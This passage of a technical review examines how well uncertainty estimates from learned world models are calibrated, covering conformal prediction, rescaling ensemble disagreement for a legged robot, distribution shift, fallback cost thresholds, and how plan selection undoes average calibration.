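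The ten-point range also averages over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the coverage from one particular set follows a Beta distribution. With the seventh of nine ratios, coverage falls between 45% and 90% for nine in ten calibration sets. With 99 episodes and a target of 68%, the range is about 60% to 75%.

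*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a lower limit on coverage for any scoring rule, so the guarantee holds even if σ is uninformative. Poor values of σ make the intervals too wide in some places and too narrow in others. Dividing errors by a good local estimate improves coverage on individual kinds of case, which is why *Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) describes these ratios as an improvement on raw errors.

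### Rescaling RWM-U

The spread given by ensemble disagreement in RWM-U, the four-legged robot's model, covered far too few outcomes. Singh tested whether multiplying the spread could correct this. Reaching 68% coverage required a multiplier of 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps, so one constant can't work at every horizon.

Singh fitted the multipliers on nine of the robot's ten recordings and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until each recording had served as the test. The table shows coverage for the released network:

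| Steps ahead | Multiplier | 1σ, one constant | 1σ, per horizon | 2σ, per horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3–6.8 | 68.6% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| 8 | 10.4–12.4 | 50.6% | 68.4% | 85.1% |
| 32 | 16.4–18.8 | 37.1% | 68.3% | 84.5% |
| 100 | 28.9–31.9 | 26.5% | 68.2% | 83.5% |
| 368 | 40.3–43.0 | 21.2% | 68.2% | 83.6% |
| *Target* | | 68% | 68% | 95% |

Multipliers fitted for each horizon restored coverage at one standard deviation. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was only 84% (95% interval 81% to 86%) against a target of 95%, because very large errors were more common than under a Gaussian. Rescaling changes the width of the predicted distribution but not its shape. A second multiplier, fitted to the 95% level, could in principle correct coverage at that level, but ten recordings are too few for the conformal guarantee.

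Because these figures are cumulative, a multiplier fitted to steps 1 to 100 could be too large for the early steps and too small for the late ones, yet still give the right pooled coverage.

Because the released network may have trained on these recordings, Singh repeated the test with rebuilt models and recordings not used to train them. Each of the 180 results was the coverage of one multiplier on one held-out unit at one horizon, and it passed if it was within ten percentage points of the 68% target. Only 72 passed. Coverage pooled over all the held-out recordings was still 67% at 100 steps, because results with too much coverage balanced those with too little.

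Rescaling may still be useful on new data despite the low pass rate. Each rebuilt model had only two unseen recordings, which left very little data for fitting and testing a multiplier, so many cells would have failed by chance. Still, the result gives little reason to trust a multiplier in any single episode.

Multipliers also did not transfer between models. Singh fitted them on the rebuilt models and applied them to the released network, then did the reverse. In 52 of 72 comparisons, coverage changed by clearly more than ten points, and the largest change was 67.5 points. A robot that retrains its world model would need new multipliers each time.

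### A good average with drift at the deepest steps

A different kind of error predictor had the same weakness when tested on pooled data. In *Round-Trip Consistency*, Scheinker (2026) trained a model that can run a simulated fluid forward or backward in time. The model predicts some number of steps forward, then runs the same number back. The mismatch between the state it returns to and the starting state is a signal of how wrong the forward prediction may be.

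Scheinker fitted a curve that converts this mismatch into an expected error with a standard deviation. On 50 held-out simulations of a magnetized fluid, the one- and two-standard-deviation intervals covered 66.3% and 95.1% of errors, close to the Gaussian targets. The corresponding figures were 51.8% and 84.3% for a predictor that used only the number of steps. The mismatch-based predictor's stated and observed coverage differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points across all coverage levels.

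That figure pools every depth from 1 to 98 steps. At individual depths of 40 steps or more, the gap reached 27 points. Giving the predictor the step number and the average mismatch over the whole rollout reduced the gap from 23 to 9 points at step 40, but only from 27 to 22 at step 80. Scheinker suggests recalibrating each depth separately or adding a conformal step, but did not test either.

The choice of calibration data mattered too. For the magnetized fluid, Scheinker could fit the predictor on the model's own training simulations. On a benchmark of turbulent flow, the model's errors were 4.8 times as large on held-out simulations as on training ones. Predictors fitted to the training errors underestimated the uncertainty, so Scheinker used separate validation simulations instead.

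No refit could make the mismatch signal useful on a third system, a layer where hot and cold gas mix. At a fixed depth, the signal had a correlation of just 0.11 with the error, and a predictor that used only the step number did better.

### When conditions change

All these repairs rely on the calibration cases resembling the cases the model will be used on. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this point about the conformal guarantee, which requires calibration ratios that represent those in use, even though the predictor itself need not be accurate.

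Recalibration can do harm under a large shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures. Recalibration helped recent models on normal images and under mild distortion, but it sometimes worsened calibration under severe distortion. The cart example shows how this could happen. If σ is twice the typical error on the calibration track, recalibration halves it. On an unfamiliar track where the original σ was correct, the recalibrated σ is half what it should be.

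Recalibrated uncertainty may not give much warning of a shift in the data either. Laves and colleagues gave images of breast tissue to a network trained to estimate age from hand scans. Its recalibrated uncertainty rose only slightly, while that of an ensemble of five networks rose more.

If the engineer knows how conditions will change, weighting the calibration cases can help. For example, if the calibration set is half smooth track and half rough, but the cart will spend 90% of its time on rough track, weighting rough cases by 1.8 and smooth cases by 0.2 would raise the constant head's value from 0.20 to 0.32, the correct rate for the new mixture. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this works only if the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes and the calibration data include every kind of input that occurs in use. Weighting therefore cannot make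 up for missing data on hard pushes at high speed.

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) applies weighted conformal prediction to a fixed world model whose actions come from a new controller. Each case is weighted according to how much more or less likely it is under the new controller, and errors in estimating these weights reduce the coverage the method can guarantee. The analysis covers one-step predictions, so it does not settle the problem of long rollouts.

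Other methods are designed to work without measured errors from the new conditions. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a classifier's own predictions as labels for new data. Coverage fell as the shift grew, and enlarging the prediction sets partly restored it. The experiment assumed that the classifier's loss on the new data was known, but an engineer without labels would have to estimate it.

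*When Environments Shift* (2026) instead generates artificial calibration data from a description of the new environment and adds a margin for the remaining difference. In simulation, its planner achieved reliable coverage in familiar and unfamiliar environments. The paper does not address shifts caused by other agents reacting to the robot's plans, leaving them to future work.

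## When should a planner distrust its own predictions?

A planner should stop relying on a prediction when acting on it has a higher expected loss than the best alternative. The decision therefore depends on the possible losses and the available alternatives as well as on the uncertainty estimate.

### The cost threshold

Suppose acting on a bad prediction leads to a loss of 10, acting on a good one leads to no loss, and a fallback, such as stopping the cart, always leads to a loss of 1. If the prediction has a probability p of being bad, acting on it has an expected loss of 10p. The planner should act on it only when 10p is less than 1, which means p must be below 10%. More generally, the threshold is the loss from the fallback divided by the loss from acting on a bad prediction. If acting on a bad prediction led to a loss of 100, the threshold would be 1%.

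The table shows what happens when a planner applies the 10% threshold to a miscalibrated head:

| Stated q | True rate | Planner's choice | Expected cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.25 | trust | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | fall back | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 | fall back | 1 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | trust | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the first row, the head's error raises the expected loss from 1 to 2.5. In the last two rows, the head is also wrong, but the planner still chooses correctly because the estimate and the true value are on the same side of the threshold. Overconfidence can raise this planner's expected loss by up to 9 per decision, while underconfidence can raise it by at most 1.

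A third option is to gather information before deciding. Suppose a gentle test push carries a penalty of 0.3 and reveals for certain whether the prediction is good. The planner then incurs 0.3, plus the fallback penalty of 1 if the prediction is bad, for an expected total of 0.3 + p. That is lower than the expected penalty for trusting the model when p is above 3.3%, and lower than the penalty for falling back immediately when p is below 70%. At p = 0.25, the expected total is 0.55. A real test would be less reliable, so it would be worth using over a narrower range of p.

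### Ways of responding to doubt

Many methods respond to uncertainty while the rollout is still imaginary. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reduces the predicted reward r of each step by a multiple of its uncertainty u:

r′ = r − λu.

When λ = 2, a step with a reward of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3 is worth 0.6. A step with a reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1 is worth 0.8, so the planner ranks it higher. RWM-U, the world model for a four-legged robot, penalizes uncertainty in the same way.

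According to Wen and colleagues, MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) ends a rollout when disagreement between models indicates that it has reached an unknown state. Such an ending needs a low reward, because otherwise a controller facing a series of steps with negative rewards could improve its predicted total by heading for an unknown state.

MACURA (Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2024) shortens rollouts where the model's error is likely to be high and lets them run longer elsewhere. Rollouts might need to be short to keep the chance of a serious error below a threshold such as 10%. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one passes 10% at the eleventh step. With a 5% chance per step, it passes 10% at the third.

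Abbas and colleagues (2020) proposed selective planning, which uses the model only where it is accurate. Elsewhere the agent needs another way to choose actions, such as a controller that learned directly from real experience.

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues flag a step if its ensemble disagreement is well above the recent average for that step number, and discard the whole rollout if the share of flagged steps reaches a set limit. Because each step is compared only with others at the same depth, later steps aren't flagged just because uncertainty normally grows over a rollout. However, the threshold for flagging a step is relative. If the scores were Gaussian and the threshold were one standard deviation above the mean, the filter would flag about 16% of steps however good or bad the model was. It can pick out the worst rollouts but cannot detect when all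 of them are unreliable.

The method also adds disagreement to the reward, so that the agent seeks out situations the model can learn from. In a driving simulator, the agent travelled 502 m on average, compared with 391 m for the standard DreamerV3 agent. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, but crash intensity per metre was about the same. Since the method changes both exploration and filtering, these totals do not show how much the filter helped.

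Replanning replaces a long prediction with a new one that starts from a fresh observation. In the robot model, Singh found no benefit from taking that observation whenever uncertainty was high. In 368-step rollouts, resetting the model to the true state whenever a physical-consistency score triggered a reset gave 10% more error than the same number of resets on a fixed schedule (95% interval 6% to 16%). Triggers based on rescaled ensemble disagreement did not beat the schedule either. A fixed schedule is therefore a sensible baseline for any planner that uses uncertainty to decide when to take a new observation.

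Handing over to a person is another fallback, but how well it works depends on timing. A warning half a second before a collision is little help to someone who needs five seconds to understand the situation. The head would have to estimate risk early enough for the person to take over, so it needs to be calibrated at that longer horizon.

### What a penalty weight can correct

A penalty such as MOPO's does not need u to be the right size. If every uncertainty value is five times too small, multiplying λ by five gives the same penalties as correct values would. An engineer who tunes λ by trying several values may make this correction without noticing the error.

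A single penalty weight λ cannot correct an error that changes with the horizon. As described above, RWM-U's disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large to cover 68% of outcomes at one step, and about 31 times as large at 100 steps. Suppose one plan has an early step with a typical error of 3 units, and another has a late step with a typical error of 9. If the disagreement values are too small by those factors, they are 3/6.6 = 0.45 and 9/31 = 0.29. For any positive λ, the plan with the smaller error then gets the larger penalty. A separate weight for each horizon would restore the right order. The problem is less serious if the penalty is only meant to discourage steps whose next prediction is doubtful.

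A penalty weight that suits one model may also be wrong for another. While RWM-U's released network simulated a good walking controller, its five heads disagreed by 0.46 on average. In simulators that Singh trained from scratch, the average disagreement was between 1.08 and 2.04. With the same penalty weight, a controller trained in one of these simulators learned to end its imagined episodes as quickly as possible, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. The episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. Singh later found design mistakes in these simulators, so the weight was probably not the only problem.

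### How planning undoes average calibration

A head can be calibrated over all the plans a planner considers and still be badly wrong about the plan it chooses. Suppose a head gives 100 plans a 20% risk of failure. Ninety of them actually fail 15% of the time. The other ten fail 65% of the time, and the world model has also overestimated their rewards. The average risk is

(90 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.65)/100 = 0.20,

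so the head is calibrated on this group. But a planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward will pick one of the ten, and its risk of failure will be 65%.

The head's output is the same for all 100 plans, so the planner's choice depends entirely on predicted reward. In this example, the prediction errors that raise the expected reward also make failure more likely. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its model then predicts a clear path, and the planner may choose it because it looks clear.

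Considering more plans makes the problem worse. If a planner draws its candidates at random from a large pool with the same proportions, the chance that at least one has an inflated reward rises quickly:

| Candidates considered | Chance of including an inflated plan | Actual risk of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 50 | 99% | 65% |

The stated risk remains 20% throughout. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that scoring more candidate actions makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. More search can therefore lead to worse decisions, even though it never lowers the predicted reward of the chosen plan.

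Choosing by the risk estimate alone does not have this effect. If the planner ignored reward, it would have no reason to prefer the ten bad plans, and a random choice among the 100 would fail 20% of the time, as predicted. If the plans have different values of q and the planner picks the lowest, the failure rate still matches q, as long as the head is calibrated at every value and the plans are independent. Among all plans with q = 0.05, 5% fail, and choosing them because of that value does not change the rate.

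A planner that always picks the lowest of 1,000 values will mostly use values that are very rare in the test data. A reliability table with ten equal bins would average those cases with many ordinary ones, so the head could be far too confident about the plans the planner picks and the table would barely show it.

Engineers can test for both problems by measuring calibration on the plans that the planner selects. They could also give the head the predicted reward as an input. In the example, the head could then learn to output 0.15 for most plans and 0.65 for those with inflated rewards. The head would need training examples of plans that looked good but failed, which a data set of ordinary driving or walking may not contain.

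Singh's robot experiments include a case where predicted rewards were misleading. Controllers trained in three rebuilt simulators had predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for one trained in the released network. But in a separate physics model, the first three fell in every episode, while the last fell in 10%. The failed controllers' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the designers' own controller. These three simulators had no uncertainty penalty, but adding one to a rebuilt five-head simulator did not fix the problem. One of the two controllers trained there stood still, and the other fell every time.

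### Evidence that uncertainty estimates help

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early case for calibrating the models that planners use. Suppose an action leads to a good state, worth 1, 80% of the time and to a bad state, worth −1, otherwise. Its true expected reward is 0.6. A model that gives the good state a 60% chance would give an expected reward of 0.2, and the planner might reject the action. Malik and colleagues proved that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a controller, averaged over the states it visits. This does not guarantee that the model will rank the actions correctly in a particular state, and when the planner changes the controller, the states visited also change.

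They repeatedly collected data, retrained the model and recalibrated it on a separate part of the data. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, this matched the leading method of the time with half as many samples. They also tested recalibration on a simpler task, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward. The total rewards on four real data sets were:

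| Data set | Original | Recalibrated | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration made almost no difference on two artificial data sets where the algorithm's assumptions held. This suggests that correcting the uncertainty caused the gains elsewhere, although the Mushroom result varied widely between runs. The algorithm uses uncertainty to decide which options to explore, so the results are weaker evidence about using uncertainty to avoid danger.

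More recently, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) studied robots moving through crowds in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*. They trained four pedestrian predictors on four data sets, once with the usual Gaussian likelihood and once with a loss that rewards correct coverage. They then tested each predictor with a planner that limits the probability of a collision, using scenarios built from recorded crowds.

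The planner's success rate rose in 10 of the 16 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in one. On average, the success rate rose from 83% to 86% and the collision rate fell from 15% to 13%. Paths were about 4% longer, as expected if the planner was keeping further away from people.

The success rate rose mostly where calibration had clearly improved. It rose in nine of the 11 comparisons where calibration error fell by more than 0.03, and in only one of the other five. However, this cutoff was chosen after the results were known, and each data set had between 44 and 108 scenarios, so some of the differences amount to a single scenario. The new loss also changed the predicted positions, which could have helped or hurt planning. In one comparison, the average position error grew from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, but the success rate still rose from 80% to 91%.

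Wen and colleagues tested whether an uncertainty estimate can identify the worst steps in imagined rollouts. Their world model assigns each transition a doubt, u = W/(W + S), where S is the evidence the model has learned for that transition and W is a constant. With W = 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01, and evidence of 6 gives 0.25. Trust is roughly 1 − u, and they multiply it across the steps of a rollout. If the doubt is 0.05 at every step, the accumulated trust after 15 steps is 0.54.

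Dropping the least trusted fifth of imagined steps removed 32% of the prediction error on HalfCheetah with camera images as input, compared with 19% when steps were chosen only by their single-step doubt. But accumulated trust can never rise during a rollout, so it partly reflects how many steps have passed. In a related test on three control tasks, dropping the deepest steps worked as well as using trust. Trust still helped among steps at the same depth, where using it removed up to 23% of the error. Using entropy, a common measure of how spread out a prediction is, removed almost none on two of the three tasks.

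An agent can also turn back when its estimated uncertainty stays high for three frames. In a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent reached the goal in 190 steps with this rule and 362 without it. This is a single pair of runs, so it doesn't show how large the benefit usually is. Across two altered mazes, 143 of 145 such turns happened inside a changed room, which is stronger evidence that the estimated uncertainty rises where the maze has changed.

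Wen and colleagues propose a further rule for planning, which multiplies each predicted reward by the accumulated trust. This makes planning more cautious only when rewards are positive. If the model predicts a reward of −10 for a crash but the trust is 0.1, the crash counts as only −1, and the plan looks safer than it would without the weighting.

### Errors that change the decision

The estimated size of a prediction error does not show whether the error would change the planner's choice. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in a model's transition probabilities can reverse which action looks better. If one push reaches the target 70% of the time and another 69%, errors of just over half a percentage point in opposite directions can make the worse push look better.

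This swap loses only one percentage point, so it matters little for a single decision between nearly equal actions. Small errors become more serious over long rollouts. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01. Under a bound from the paper, a planner comparing two actions over ten steps would need a predicted advantage of more than 0.9, out of a possible 10, to be certain which is better. Over 100 steps, it would need more than 99 out of a possible 100. These are worst-case figures, and real errors would often partly cancel.

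A prediction can also be completely wrong without affecting the value of any plan. For example, a model might always predict that the cart will stop in the left of two equally good bays, when it always stops in the right one.

Zhu and colleagues compare the predicted advantage of a new plan over a trusted one with a bound on the relevant model error. If the advantage exceeds the bound plus a margin for estimation error, the planner acts on the model. If the advantage is promising but too small to be certain, the planner gathers more evidence. Otherwise, it keeps the trusted plan. For example, with an advantage of 0.30 and a margin of 0.05, the planner would act on the model if the bound were 0.20 and gather more evidence if it were 0.40.

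Conformal calibration can set the error bound in a rule for accepting plans. It limits the share of all plans that are both harmful and accepted. The share of accepted plans that are harmful can be higher. For example, if the limit is 5% and the rule accepts only 10% of plans, up to half of the accepted plans could be harmful.

In tests with language models that call software tools, Llama-3.1-8B completed 63% of tasks without a world model and 51% when it always followed one. It completed 92% with the Dual-Frontier rule and 76% with a rule that simply lowered uncertain scores. Knowing when to use the world model clearly mattered, but some of the improvement may have come from the extra evidence the Dual-Frontier rule collected.

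Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how closely prediction error is related to decision quality. In their simulated grid, an agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers describing the state affect the task, and the other six describe distractions such as a randomly moving object. They compared 55 world models using the same planner. Total prediction error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the planner's success, while error on the six relevant numbers had a correlation of −0.84. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% had success rates of 97% and 37%.

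A perfectly calibrated uncertainty head could have the same weakness if its target were total error. It would correctly give both models similar values, so the planner would have no reason to distrust the one that fails. The error target should therefore cover only what affects the decision, such as the cart's distance from a wall. The size of the threshold also matters, because position errors in the grid did no harm until they were large enough to put the agent in the wrong cell.

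Choosing the target in advance can be hard because relevance depends on the task. When Wang, Fan and Huang changed the task so that a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two goals was safe, the ranking of their models reversed. They also tried to use a learned model to estimate which numbers mattered, but reported a negative result.

Kim and colleagues question whether a model's own uncertainty is the right signal at all, since video models can be confident about actions that are far from their training data. Their method, CURE, instead measures how well the training data cover the actions being compared. For each alternative action, it calculates a certificate:

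predicted advantage − model error × coverage gap.

The coverage gap grows when either action is rare in the data. Suppose the model error is 0.02 and the planner compares two actions. If each makes up half the data, the gap is 2, so the predicted advantage must exceed 0.04 for the planner to trust it. If one makes up 0.1% of the data, the gap is about 32, and the advantage must exceed 0.63.

When the certificate fails because of poor coverage, CURE collects new data on the rare actions. When the data cover the actions but the actions' scores are too close to tell apart, it runs more rollouts. On a simulated task of pushing objects across a table, decisions that passed the certificate were on average 0.06 worse than the best available action, compared with 0.38 for those that failed it. On a simulated robot arm, the gaps were 0.07 and 0.38. Video quality did not separate good decisions from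 bad ones. These planners choose one action and follow it for the whole video, so the results may not extend to planners that choose a new action at every step.

### Better predictions without better walking

Singh's robot audit shows that a network can predict more accurately and still produce controllers that fail. Singh made 18 copies of the released RWM-U network, trained each a little further on data from a physics model of the robot, and then used each copy as a simulator to train controllers. All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the original did at one and eight steps ahead. But in 13 of them, most of the controllers failed to make the robot walk. With the original training settings, as few as 20 updates were enough to cause this.

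Choosing a simulator by its short-range accuracy would have been a mistake, because the three copies with the lowest one-step error all produced failing controllers. These three averaged about 0.07, the same as standing still, on a scale where the designers' controller scored 0.94. The three best simulators averaged 0.60.

The accuracy tests used movements recorded from a good controller, but a controller in training tries many other movements. The ten recordings that Singh used to build the earlier simulators contained no falls. In those simulators, at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall, while the same controllers fell in all 80 physics episodes. An uncertainty head trained only on such recordings would have no examples of prediction errors during a fall.

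The ranking improved when Singh ran a trusted controller inside each simulator and measured either how well it followed its commands or how much the five heads disagreed while it walked. Both measures had rank correlations of about 0.8 with how well newly trained controllers walked. This is encouraging evidence for using ensemble disagreement to choose between simulators. However, all 19 simulators were the released network or copies of it, so both measures may simply show how far each copy had moved from the original.

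The audit leaves open whether uncertainty estimates are useful for control. RWM-U's penalty used badly scaled disagreement, and Singh lists testing a calibrated penalty as future work. The physics model was also Singh's own, and none of these controllers ran on a real robot.

### Sigmoid heads have yet to pass this test

None of these studies tested a sigmoid uncertainty head inside a planner. They used recalibrated probability distributions, Gaussian predictions, learned evidence, ensemble disagreement, error bounds or coverage of the training data. Mei and colleagues measured the calibration of the sigmoid head in C3, their robot-video model, but did not test whether the head improved a robot's decisions. The closest result comes from the MICE study of tool-calling language models. Its sigmoid estimator was well calibrated, but when mistakes were heavily penalized, it did no better than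 never calling a tool.

A useful test would run the same planner with the sigmoid head, a constant value and a simple step count, with thresholds adjusted so that all three versions fall back equally often. Otherwise, a head could appear to help just by making the planner more cautious. Suppose 10% of decisions lead to a collision without a fallback, and 7% do when the head triggers the fallback on 20% of decisions. If the fallback is always safe, using it on a random 20% of decisions would reduce collisions to 8%, so the head's estimates would account for only one of the three percentage points.
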